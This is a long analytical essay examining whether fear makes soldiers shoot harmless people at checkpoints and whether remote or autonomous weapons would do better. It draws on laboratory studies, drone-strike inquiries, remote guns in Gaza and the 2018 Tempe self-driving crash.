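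Under threat, both groups shot gunmen faster and more reliably. The recruits also shot more people holding phones, while the civilians showed no clear change in that error. The recruits' increase in both correct and mistaken shootings fits a lower threshold for shooting.

People with more activity in a brain region linked to freezing then shot gunmen faster, without making more errors. Freezing therefore looks more like preparation than paralysis. This fits Gladwin's earlier work, described in *Freeze for action*, in which people froze more when they were armed and could respond to the threat than when they were unarmed.

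Fear can even improve discrimination. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022) flashed a faint striped pattern at 52 people and asked whether they had seen it. Under threat of shock, participants detected the pattern 68 per cent of the time instead of 65. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.55 to 1.66, and their threshold for reporting a pattern did not change. The gain is small, and participants had to wait four seconds before answering, so the study did not test rushed decisions.

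Wormwood, Lynn and colleagues (2016) studied people from the area hit by the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Participants who saw the attack presented in a negative light were worse at telling guns from other objects in a shooting game, especially those whom the bombing had affected most. Their threshold for shooting did not seem to change. A follow-up, *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, compared people tested at different times. Participants were worse at telling guns from other objects when recent news about the marathon had been more negative, and again their threshold showed no clear link to the news.

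A mild threat in the laboratory slightly improved people's discrimination, while reminders of a bombing made it worse. Soldiers at a checkpoint may feel both kinds of fear, since the road may be dangerous now and a bomb may have killed friends there two days ago. Nobody has tested how the two combine. *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues* used the task closest to reading intent, in which people judged whether someone's ambiguous actions were aggressive. Threat of shock changed neither their discrimination nor their threshold.

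### Anger and lack of sleep

Anger can also affect a gunner's judgement. For *Emotion Guided Threat Detection* (2010), Baumann and DeSteno ran five experiments in which they put people into various moods and asked them to decide quickly whether someone was holding a gun. Baumann told Northeastern University's *3Qs* that angry participants more often mistook wallets and cameras for guns. She describes this as a bias towards seeing threats, which suggests a lower threshold for deciding that an object is a gun. The finding supports Arkin's point about anger but isn't evidence about fear. Bill Lewinski, who runs an institute that studies police shootings, told Police1 that the work was solid but warned against applying it too broadly to real shootings.

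Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011), in *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, compared the effects of fear and a wish for revenge. Of their 249 American students, some imagined being ambushed in a hostile city, others imagined having at their mercy a fighter who had ambushed a friend, and the rest imagined visiting a foreign market. All of them then played soldiers in Iraq who had to sort faces into friends and enemies by a letter that flashed up for a twentieth of a second or less. The students who had imagined their own ambush told the letters apart best, and those who had imagined a chance for revenge did worst.

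Both groups also became more inclined to call Arab men enemies, although the researchers had told them that ethnicity and sex were irrelevant to the task. In Iraq, where most drivers were Arab men, such a bias would lower the threshold for judging nearly everyone on the road an enemy. But students identifying letters face a very different task from soldiers judging cars, and the letters always showed who was an enemy if the students could read them in time.

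Lack of sleep probably makes friend-or-enemy decisions worse, though the evidence is thin. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review, includes a 2019 experiment in which 15 soldiers made more friend-or-enemy errors after one night with two hours' sleep, and again after a second. They hit about as many enemies as before. This suggests they became worse at telling friend from enemy, since a lower threshold for shooting should also have raised the number of enemies hit.

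In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 32 Dutch soldiers cleared virtual rooms before and after a night without sleep. Sleep loss had no significant effect on shooting errors. But the soldiers had practised by the second test, and each test allowed for only four wrongful shootings, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. The special forces made fewer errors than the support troops. In earlier experiments summarised in *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, sleep loss also impaired the shooting of ordinary troops but not of special forces.

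The soldiers at the Calipari roadblock were ordinary troops, and they were tired. A machine doesn't get tired, so it would have an advantage there even over a soldier who was not afraid.

### Why it matters which one fear changes

In studies where frightened people had to decide under time pressure whether to shoot, researchers who could tell what had changed mostly found a lower threshold for shooting. The evidence is mixed on how fear affects people's ability to tell threats from non-threats.

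A commander can try to correct a low threshold by ordering soldiers to wait for a clearer sign of an attack and having them practise this. That may not be enough, because the 2015 officers still shot more harmless people under threat after three weeks of training. A machine would keep to whatever threshold people had set, even the day after a bombing. If fear mainly lowers the threshold, this consistency is the most that a machine gains from having no fear.

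Hashemi's participants shot fewer harmless people when they were safe, but they also more often failed to shoot gunmen. A checkpoint gunner with a higher threshold for shooting also lets more bombs through, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cars.

Lost discrimination is a different problem, because telling a soldier to be more certain won't help him tell a confused driver from a bomber. He needs better light, more distance, more sleep, or someone else to take over. If fear takes away this ability in soldiers but not in machines, a machine could spare harmless drivers without letting more bombs through. The case for autonomous weapons would be much stronger if fear regularly had this effect, but the main shooting experiments don't show that it does.

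The wrongful shots in the cannon experiment don't fit neatly into either category. An officer who fires before he can see the suspect's hands has such a low threshold for shooting that his ability to discriminate no longer matters. He could see well enough if he waited. He needs a reason to pause, which the American army's fourth S, "split-second observation", was meant to provide.

### From a screen to a road

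Most of these experiments tested police officers, who may differ from soldiers. In the two soldier experiments that reported figures for wrongful shots, threat had a smaller effect, four percentage points in one and none in the other. Soldiers may cope better, but the design of the belts may also explain the difference. The belts gave a shock for shooting a friend as well as for missing an enemy, so the soldiers had a reason not to shoot too readily. With the cannon, only gunmen were dangerous. That is closer to a checkpoint, where a gunner may die after sparing a bomber but is usually unhurt after killing a harmless driver.

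The experiments used plastic pellets and shocks to the waist, which are much less dangerous than a car bomb. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues acknowledged that their pellet cannon caused only modest anxiety compared with a real armed encounter, and that their officers were less anxious by nature than most people. Real danger could have a larger effect on the decision to shoot, or a smaller one on a soldier who has carried out 1,000 traffic checks and got used to the risk, as the arrest teams apparently had.

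The biggest difference is time. A person has half a second to judge a suspect who appears with a handgun, while a gunner may watch a car for six seconds and give several warnings. Firing at first sight is therefore a better model for a foot patrol surprised at a corner, or for the soldiers in Tal Afar who opened fire almost together. The knife experiment is a better model for a car, because the threat comes steadily closer and fear changes the distance at which a person fires. If fear made a gunner fire at a car doing 60 km/h when it was 60 metres away instead of 50, the driver would have 0.6 seconds less to brake.

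Even so, waiting half a second longer lets an officer in the laboratory see whether a person is holding a gun, but a gunner at a checkpoint often still sees only headlights. The ambiguous camouflage in Cantelon's experiment is closer to the gunner's situation, and soldiers in that condition shot more than a quarter of the friendly targets whether or not they faced a shock.

Laboratory percentages don't carry over to checkpoints, because the base rates are so different. Spangler's soldiers met an enemy in half the trials, whereas fewer than two in 100 suspicious drivers in Iraq were attackers. People who meet many attackers get into the habit of shooting. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, most targets called for a shot, and soldiers wrongly fired at about 40 per cent of those that did not, whether or not they were mentally tired. The direction of the effect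 might still carry over, and perhaps its rough proportion.

Fear may also do harm before anyone considers shooting. In *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017), officers had to arrest an uncooperative suspect. The more anxious officers communicated worse and used force less proportionately. At a checkpoint, a hurried or confusing signal from a soldier makes a harmless driver more likely to respond wrongly.

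A frightened soldier's warning shots may also go astray. A meta-analysis cited in *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* found that pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8 per cent but only slightly increased wrong decisions. *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011) had also reported a loss of accuracy, in 27 officers whose opponent shot back with soap cartridges. Fear may therefore explain why some people are hit by shots that soldiers aimed at the road or the engine.

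### The case for fear

*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* explains why it may be sensible to settle for weaker evidence when in danger. A person who hears a pop in a dark alley does well to assume it is a gunshot and run, even if it was probably a champagne cork, because the mistake only leads to an unnecessary run. But when a gunner at a checkpoint mistakes something harmless for a threat, the driver is the one harmed. Fear may therefore set a threshold for shooting that suits the soldier but is far too low for the people on the road.

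Fear also speeds people up, which sometimes helps them. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training*, a study of police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects took 360 milliseconds to raise a gun and fire, while officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to respond. The 26 milliseconds that the anxious Dutch officers gained could therefore save a life when, for example, a patrol meets a gunman in a doorway. But a car at 60 km/h moves less than half a metre in that time, so the extra speed makes almost no difference when soldiers at a checkpoint face a distant car.

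A better argument is that fear carries information. The soldiers in Amiriyah were edgy because a sniper had hit one of their comrades at the same intersection the day before. They were right to think the place was dangerous, and a gunner who felt nothing there would have missed that. But the useful information is the sniper attack itself, which people could give to a machine or a calm soldier as a higher base rate of attacks at that intersection. They could also limit how much the attack counted and for how long, which a frightened person can't easily do.

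Some of what a soldier senses may be harder to pass on. He may feel uneasy because the street is emptier than usual, without being able to say why. Such feelings can be wrong, as when the soldiers in Gregory's files had bad feelings about a man with a potato. None of these experiments tested how accurate they are.

De Voogd's and Becker's results also suggest that fear can focus a person's attention. A soldier who had lost all fear might become careless. This is not an argument against machines, since they don't need fear to keep watching, but a fair test should compare the machine with an alert soldier, whose fear may be helping him see.

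### The mistakes calm people make

| Experiment | Harmless people shot when calmer | Harmless people shot under threat | Reduction when calmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nieuwenhuys and colleagues | 11.8% | 18.3% | 35% |
| The 2015 follow-up, in Li and Cui | 9.7% | 16.5% | 41% |
| Spangler and colleagues | 12% | 16% | 25% |
| Cantelon and colleagues, clear pattern | 11% | 12% | No significant change |
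| Cantelon and colleagues, ambiguous pattern | 29% | 27% | No significant change |

Even in the experiments where fear increased wrongful shots the most, officers still fired about 60 per cent as many when they were calmer. A machine that behaved like the officers in the cannon experiment but was never anxious would still have shot about one in eight of the people who surrendered. Removing fear might have a larger effect where the danger is real, but nobody has measured that.

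Calm people's error rates also vary widely from task to task. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) tested 52 German police cadets with video scenarios in a firing range and recorded no wrongful shootings. In the fatigue experiment, by contrast, participants shot at 40 per cent of the harmless targets. A claim that a machine beats "the human error rate" is therefore meaningless unless the machine and the people did the same task.

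Skill may matter more than fear. In a Canadian experiment that Li and Cui review, a suspect sometimes drew a phone instead of a gun. When he drew a phone, eight of 13 novice officers (61.5 per cent) shot him, compared with two of 11 elite officers (18.2 per cent). With so few officers, the true gap could be much smaller. The elite officers kept their eyes on the suspect's hand, while most novices glanced at their own weapon just before they fired.

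## Do people who fire from a safe distance make fewer mistakes?

A soldier who fires a weapon remotely still uses human judgement, but he won't die if he lets a bomber through. Comparing remote operators with gunners at the post is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether danger makes soldiers shoot harmless people. If it does, the operators should shoot fewer harmless people than the gunners do, without missing more attackers.

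### What autonomy would have to add

Suppose that in every 10,000 suspicious approaches, gunners at the post wrongly fire on 50 cars, remote operators on 30 and an autonomous weapon on 25, and that all three stop the same number of bombs. Replacing the gunners with the autonomous weapon would spare 25 cars:

50 − 25 = (50 − 30) + (30 − 25) = 20 + 5

Getting the gunner out of danger accounts for 20 of those 25, and autonomy for only five. An army could have spared the 20 by giving the gunner a screen and a bunker. If the autonomous weapon wrongly fired on 40 cars, it would still do better than the gunners at the post but worse than the remote operators.

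Bogosian, a former artillery soldier who opposes campaigns against autonomous weapons, applies the same reasoning to the fear that these weapons will make wars more frequent by sparing soldiers' lives. He points out that a remotely controlled vehicle would have the same effect. Autonomy may have advantages over remote control, such as not needing a radio link or a rested operator, but remote control already lets a gunner wait without risking their life.

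### Uruzgan, February 2010

At about 3 am on 21 February 2010, 12 US Special Forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* and its sequels use the US Army inquiry's file of more than 2,000 pages to reconstruct what happened next.

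Just before 5 am, a gunship crew found three vehicles five or six kilometres away, heading towards the village. The air controller on the ground immediately called them "bad", before anyone knew who was inside. He later told the inquiry he had been very anxious, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). It was his last mission before going home, and he had survived several bomb attacks.

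A Predator drone then followed the vehicles. Its pilot and camera operator were at an air base in Nevada, and video analysts watched the same footage in Florida. They had more than three and a half hours to work out who was in the vehicles, about 2,000 times as long as a gunner has when he first sees a car six seconds away.

The vehicles held more than 30 civilians. Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. The drone crew interpreted nearly everything the passengers did as hostile.

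| What the camera showed | How the drone crew read it | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Men keeping watch at a stop | Guards protecting a commander | They were afraid of the Taliban |
| People praying at dawn | Typical Taliban behaviour | Devout Muslims pray at dawn |
| Hardly any weapons | Men hiding weapons in their clothes or vehicles | They had few weapons or none |
| A child helping to load a vehicle | Perhaps a teenager | Families were travelling with children |
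| The vehicles turning west, away from the village | Perhaps an attempt to get round the soldiers' flank | They were making for the main road |

The analysts in Florida were more doubtful. When they reported a child, the camera operator swore and asked where, and the pilot told the controller about "possible" children. The crew later described the children as in their early teens. When the vehicles turned west, the lead analyst wrote that they were too far from the soldiers to be outflanking them. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the crew never passed this assessment on. The pilot told the inquiry that he had made "the most conservative call", meaning the one that kept the soldiers on the ground safe. One of the inquiry's officers had taken "conservative" to mean not firing.

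Estimates of how soon the vehicles could reach the soldiers varied widely. Staff at Kandahar measured the straight-line distance as 12.8 km. The ground commander thought the vehicles could arrive in 15 to 20 minutes, while one helicopter pilot thought they would need about three hours. To meet the commander's estimate, the vehicles would have had to average at least 38 km/h, even if they could have driven straight across the mountains. They had rarely exceeded 16 km/h earlier, though they had since sped up.

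Senior officers were watching too. A colonel at Bagram, who had not looked at a map, believed the vehicles were still approaching the village and pressed for a strike. A military lawyer at Kandahar saw no grounds for one, and officers there agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander did not know about this plan. He thought the Taliban were surrounding him, so he cleared two helicopters already nearby to attack.

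The helicopter crews destroyed the vehicles at 8.46 am, 21 km from the village, according to Holder's *Compliance Trap* (2022). U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Nobody found weapons in the wreckage. The crews had heard about three weapons and 21 men of military age, but nothing about children, according to an account quoted by Dead Wild Roses (2015).

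The Uruzgan strike is an imperfect test of remote firing, because the Predator crew watched and advised but did not fire. The commander who ordered it thought he was in danger, but he waited for hours, partly to let the vehicles come closer. Meanwhile the crew, who were in no danger, talked eagerly about destroying the vehicles. The official findings credited the commander with "tactical patience" and blamed the crew for inaccurate reporting.

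### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a car at a family home in Kabul. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine others. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and 169 Afghans at the airport a few days earlier. US forces had intelligence about another attack and believed Ahmadi's white Toyota Corolla was the car it described. The Post Millennial reported that they thought they had to hit the car before it got closer to the airport. They had watched Ahmadi from the air for eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021).

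The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), his team interviewed 29 people and he found no criminal negligence. He blamed poor communication, errors in carrying out the strike, and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice or accept what fits one's existing beliefs. He did not question the original intelligence but, in remarks quoted by Janes, said the mistake was probably in linking it to "that house, and that car".

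Concluding that a car held the bomb because it fitted the description ignores the base rate. If 1,000 cars in Kabul fitted the description and one held a bomb, the chance that any particular one of them held it would be only 1 in 1,000. The watchers also had Ahmadi's movements as evidence, but they interpreted those movements assuming he was the bomber.

Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that Said's review found evidence of children at the house two minutes before the launch. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US government, told Schifrin and Rogin that civilians had been just outside the camera's view. A wider view in those last two minutes might have saved them, but a checkpoint gunner almost never has that long before firing.

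The people thought to be in danger were the troops and civilians at the airport. Said's full report is classified, so it's hard to tell whether anyone who helped decide on the strike was also there. If so, the Kabul strike is weaker evidence about people who have no reason to fear for themselves.

### Fear for others, or expectation?

The Predator crew in Nevada cannot have feared for their own lives, but they may have feared for the soldiers at Khod, which would have lowered their threshold for calling the vehicles hostile. They may also have expected to see the Taliban and so misread the evidence, which would have made them worse at telling attackers from civilians.

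The pilot, in Nevada, told the inquiry that he felt he was in the situation "along with" the troops. He had talked to their controller by radio for hours, and perhaps he picked up the soldiers' fear that way. The analysts in Florida, who were more doubtful about the threat, had no direct contact with the controller. But the lead analyst also had her own reason for caution. She worked for a contractor and worried that the Air Force might complain to her employer if she made a bad call.

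The evidence for expectation is stronger. The crew counted even the absence of visible weapons against the people they were watching. A clue should change the odds that someone is an attacker like this:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if hostile ÷ chance of the clue if harmless)

Attackers and harmless people are about equally likely to pray at dawn, so that clue has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Harmless people are more likely to have no visible weapons and to drive away from the soldiers, so suppose each of those clues has a ratio of ½. If the odds that the people are hostile start at 1 to 1, the three clues lower them to 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. A crew that wrongly treats each clue as three times as likely from an attacker ends up with odds of 27 to 1, or 96 per cent.

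The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more time to watch may not prevent a mistake. Someone who misreads every clue grows more certain of the wrong conclusion the longer he watches. In both cases the watchers had hours, and that did not save the people they were watching.

Holder argues that the Predator crew focused on establishing the conditions the rules required for a strike, such as weapons and "tactical manoeuvring", and gave little thought to whether they might be wrong. He is persuasive about this case, though he acknowledges that one case can't show how common the problem is.

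The analysts and the lawyer showed that people out of danger don't always lean towards shooting. In September 2009, two American jets circled over a crowd around hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz. A German commander at a base 10 km away had declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although no coalition troops were nearby. The pilots were reluctant to bomb and suggested scattering the crowd with a show of force, but the commander overruled them and they bombed. Estimates of the civilian dead range from 60 to more than 140.

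### Guns fired from a control room

Remotely fired guns are a much better comparison for checkpoints than drone strikes are. Israel has built unmanned armoured towers along its border with Gaza, each about 15 feet tall with a machine gun hidden inside. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) describes cameras that work at night, a radar for fog, and soldiers, mostly women, who operate the towers from a central location. The towers were meant partly to replace patrols, which Palestinian fighters often attacked.

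The operators avoid that danger, but they may have to watch many views at once. In an observation room on the same border, each soldier watched three screens with five views each, according to Michigan Public (2016). If she divided her attention equally among the 15 views, each would get four seconds a minute. She may therefore not see someone until he is close to the fence, which would leave her little time to judge whether he is a threat.

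In 2022 the Israeli army also installed remote-controlled guns in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank where soldiers often clash with people throwing stones. The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that soldiers fire the guns from inside a guard tower. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist there, said residents feared that someone might misuse or hack them and that nobody would be held accountable.

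More recent reports come from Gaza, where the Israeli army holds the territory behind the ceasefire's "yellow line". In June 2026, the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights reported machine guns and cameras on cranes at 23 sites there, and said that soldiers fired some of the guns remotely (*Ongoing Genocide in Gaza*, 2026). UNICEF said that a crane-mounted gun had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent, according to The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026). Mohanna and Bigot (2026) reported in *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* that people have begun to avoid rooftops and open ground.

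It is often unclear who fired a particular bullet. Khalil al-Masri, 43, was sitting in a Gaza City café when a bullet hit him in the head, according to the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. The fire reportedly came from an area with both cranes and ordinary army positions. The case of the girl in the tent is clearer, but UNICEF's statement doesn't establish whether the operator was in the crane or elsewhere, or whether he aimed at her.

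Witnesses say Israel has also used small armed drones in Gaza. In NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024), Adeeb Shaqfa said one shot and killed his son Saher, 32, as they walked in Rafah on a quiet afternoon, then fired on people who tried to help. The Israeli military told NPR that it was unaware of the incident and that what he described did not fit its directives. A single soldier can launch and operate a small drone (Syed, 2026), so there may be no analyst or lawyer to question what he sees.

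If these accounts are right, an operator's fear for his own life is a poor explanation for the shots, because an unarmed person in a tent or a distant street can't hurt him. Stray fire, permissive orders or a belief that the person was a fighter could explain them. Soldiers who were present also shot people near the line. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights reports that on 14 June 2026, soldiers in a house called out to two men and a three-year-old boy, then opened fire when the boy's father ran, carrying him, and killed the boy.

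Orders affect how readily soldiers fire, both in person and remotely. In *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*, Green Shaulov (2026) quoted field commanders who said their troops had been told to use arrest procedures near the line instead of lethal fire. The army denied that it had changed the rules. If the officers are right and remote operators began shooting fewer people at about that time, the drop might be due to the orders rather than the operators' safety.

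### Have researchers compared remote and present shooters?

Nobody appears to have tested gunners at a post and remote operators on the same approaches and counted how many harmless people and attackers each group shot. The nearest comparison is Lewis's 2013 study for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, which used military records from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. According to Geographical Imaginations, Lewis found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft.

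That counts against the idea that remote operators are safer for civilians, but it is weak evidence about fear, because pilots of conventional aircraft were fairly safe too. The Taliban had no aircraft and could seldom shoot one down. The two kinds of aircraft may also have had different targets. Drones released only 572 of about 10,500 bombs and missiles in those two years, so a few disastrous strikes could greatly affect their record.

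A better test would pair similar checkpoints and randomly assign a remote gunner to one in each pair, with the same rules, lights and barriers at both. It would also record approaches that ended without a shot. A cheaper version could use a simulator in which some trials included attacks and only the people playing gunners at the post faced a mild shock. Laboratory work on fear suggests that those people might fire sooner.

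### Delay, a narrow view and silence

Remote control can also cause mistakes that a gunner at the post would avoid. The Predator's pictures travelled by satellite to Germany and then by cable to Nevada. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a communications satellite and come back down, so seeing a car and sending back a command takes about half a second, plus any delay in the equipment. A car at 60 km/h covers 8 metres in that time. A cable from the gun to a nearby bunker would avoid almost all of that delay, and an enemy can't jam it by radio.

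The narrow view did more harm in Uruzgan. A member of the drone crew compared it to looking through a soda straw. The camera mostly followed the lead pickup, which carried only men, while the women and children were in the other two vehicles. The infrared picture showed warm shapes but little detail. The crew could identify the vehicles better than the people, but still spent hours arguing about whether one was a Ford or a jeep. At a checkpoint, a second, fixed camera could show the whole road while the operator zoomed in on one car.

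The video also had no sound. A gunner on the road might hear brakes, a failing engine or a child crying, and a driver can see him wave. An army could give a remote post microphones, loudspeakers and bright signals, but a driver may not realise that signals from an unmanned tower mean he should stop. In Uruzgan, weak radio links also made it hard for people to share what they knew. If the link to a remotely controlled gun fails, soldiers can't fire it and need another way to stop a bomber.

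Senior officers told the Los Angeles Times, in *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, that drones had made it much easier to tell friend from foe. The newspaper added that video can lead commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing. In the case it described, a drone strike killed two Americans, and the people involved were in four different places.

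### How airstrikes differ from checkpoints

A drone crew cannot wave a driver down, so it never sees how he responds to a warning. Remote gunners at a checkpoint could use every warning step from spotlight to warning shot, and they would get much of their evidence from the driver's reaction. They would also have seconds rather than hours in which to build up a false story about him. Expectation would probably do less harm at a checkpoint than it did in Uruzgan and Kabul, and those cases probably leave out most of the benefit of being able to wait a little longer.

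Both strikes are also well known because they went wrong. An operator who watches a suspicious car for an hour and decides not to fire is unlikely to prompt an inquiry, just as soldiers seldom reported drivers who stopped at the first light. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, Said warned against generalising from Kabul, which he called "very unique". Lewis disagrees and says he has seen the same patterns in thousands of strikes. His wider experience makes him more convincing about how often the errors recur, but he too was describing strikes, not cases in which operators decided to spare people. Researchers could count those cases using recordings from cameras on border towers, if armies kept the recordings and gave them access.

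## Can a machine tell a confused driver from an attacker?

If an army moves the gunner out of danger, a person still has to judge what the driver means to do. An autonomous weapon would have to make that judgment from sensor readings alone. It would detect the vehicle, track it, classify it and the people inside, predict its path, and infer the driver's intent. Driverless cars go through much the same steps on public roads every day, so their successes and failures are useful evidence, even though nobody in ordinary traffic is trying to attack them.

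### What the sensors measure

The test car in a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, carried a typical set of sensors, described in a report by the NTSB, the US government's accident investigator. Radar times the echoes of radio waves it sends out, and lidar does the same with laser light. The car's long-range radar reached up to 180 metres in a narrow beam, a distance a car covers in 10.8 seconds at 60 km/h. Its lidar reached a little over 100 metres in every direction. The gunners at the Calipari roadblock first saw the Italian car when it was 140 metres away.

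Radar works in darkness and dust. Lidar also works at night because it supplies its own light, but thick dust scatters the beam. Ordinary cameras need light, and headlights pointed at the lens can wash out everything behind them. Thermal cameras detect body heat in complete darkness, but window glass blocks the radiation they measure, so they can show a man walking up the road but not the people in a closed car. On a dusty night, these sensors would give a machine a car's exact position and speed but almost no information about the people inside.

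Software tracks a car by linking successive detections of it, which gives its speed and direction. Radar also measures speed directly, from the change in the frequency of the echo. The machine has a clear advantage here over the soldiers who watched the Italian car and estimated its speed at anywhere from 50 to 80 miles an hour.

A classifier is software that assigns what a sensor records to a category, such as "car" or "rifle". Telling a car from a lorry at 100 metres in daylight is easy, but counting the heads inside is harder. If a camera's picture is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 30 degrees, a head 15 centimetres across fills about 11 pixels at 100 metres and 37 at 30 metres. A zoom lens that covers 10 degrees gives 34 pixels at 100 metres, but it narrows the view, which caused trouble in Uruzgan. No lens helps if the windscreen reflects the sky or the children are lying on the back seat.

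Path prediction combines a car's recent movement with an assumption about where such a car usually goes. This is very useful in a city, but it is little help in judging a driver's intent at a checkpoint, because every car on the road will reach the post. The important question is whether the car will stop in time, which depends on what the driver does next.

No sensor measures intent, so software has to estimate it from observable signs that tend to accompany it. By 2011, American soldiers had been judging hostile intent at checkpoints for eight years. That year, *From the Mind to the Feet*, an Air University essay collection for US defence officials, acknowledged in its foreword that nearly everyone thought intent was essential but no coherent body of research dealt with it.

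### Failed brakes or a bomb

Two hypothetical cars come into view 100 metres from a checkpoint on different days, each travelling at 60 km/h. One driver has a bomb, and the other's brakes have failed. An automatic spotlight immediately shines on each windscreen. The harmless driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which both cars travel 25 metres at a steady speed. He then takes his foot off the accelerator and stamps on the brake pedal, which has no effect.

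If a confused driver takes his foot off the accelerator on a level road, his car, still in gear, loses perhaps half a metre per second every second. After two seconds it has slowed from 60 km/h to 56. A radar would detect that, but the car is now 43 metres away. If the road drops by five metres in every 100, gravity cancels the loss, and his car produces the same readings as an attacker's car held at a steady speed. Slowing down also doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker can lift his foot too.

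The harmless driver may then steer for the ditch. If he starts a fairly sharp swerve 40 metres from the post, he will be about 26 metres away by the time he is one metre off his old line. The earlier examples assumed that a bomb could kill people at the post from 30 metres, so waiting to see the swerve would let an attacker get close enough to kill them.

Other signals could separate the two cars sooner.

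| Signal | Where a sensor could pick it up | Why it helps | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people in the car | About 100 m by day with a zoom lens, much closer at night | Almost all car bombers in Iraq travelled alone | Many harmless drivers are alone too |
| Load on the suspension | A few tens of metres, from the gap above the wheels | A heavy bomb makes the car sit low | Passengers, cement, stiffer springs |
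| Traces of explosive | At the search area | It is evidence of the bomb itself | An attacker doesn't wait to be searched |
| Response to a warning | Anywhere, once the driver has had time to react | An attacker who stops gives up the attack, at least for the moment | Bad brakes, bad eyesight, misunderstood signals |

If a car's rear springs sink one centimetre for every 50 kilograms, a 200-kilogram bomb in the boot lowers the back by about four centimetres. Three passengers on the back seat lower it by about as much, so a machine can tell little from the car's height until it has also counted the people. A car that sits low and has only the driver visible is more suspicious than a car with just one of those features.

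Detecting explosive vapour is no use at a distance. Most military explosives give off very little vapour, and even in a wind of 5 metres per second, it would take 20 seconds to drift the 100 metres that the car covers in six.

A driver's response to a warning is probably the best signal. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of harmless drivers brake within two seconds of hearing a siren and only 10 per cent of attackers do. Failing to brake in that time then multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, and braking divides them by nine. But if attackers are rare enough, a driver who hasn't braked is still probably harmless, and may simply have failed brakes.

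Software that combines clues by multiplying their likelihood ratios treats the clues as independent, which they often aren't. A builder fetching cement may be alone in a car that sits low and brakes slowly under the weight. His innocent errand explains all three clues, but the software would count each as separate evidence and could rate him a near-certain bomber.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a human operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at night. None of the sensors had failed. According to the NTSB report, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was going 44 miles an hour, and from then on the software kept changing its classification of her.

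| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Staying where it is, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
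| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying where it is, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

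When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Even without the delay, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed, and it had about 22. The engineers hadn't programmed it to brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't avoid, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had looked down for five of the last six seconds.

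A gun with the same flaw might classify an approaching vehicle as a car, then a van, then a car again, and each time lose the evidence that the driver had been slowing down. The one-second delay is less comparable. Waiting was dangerous for Uber's car because a miss meant a death, while a false alarm meant a needless jolt. At a checkpoint, waiting might spare the driver, because a false alarm can kill him.

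Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its classification changed. The company told investigators that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). That is a large improvement, but it applies to a crash the engineers had already analysed. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash without exposing the problem.

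### The Baltimore County alert

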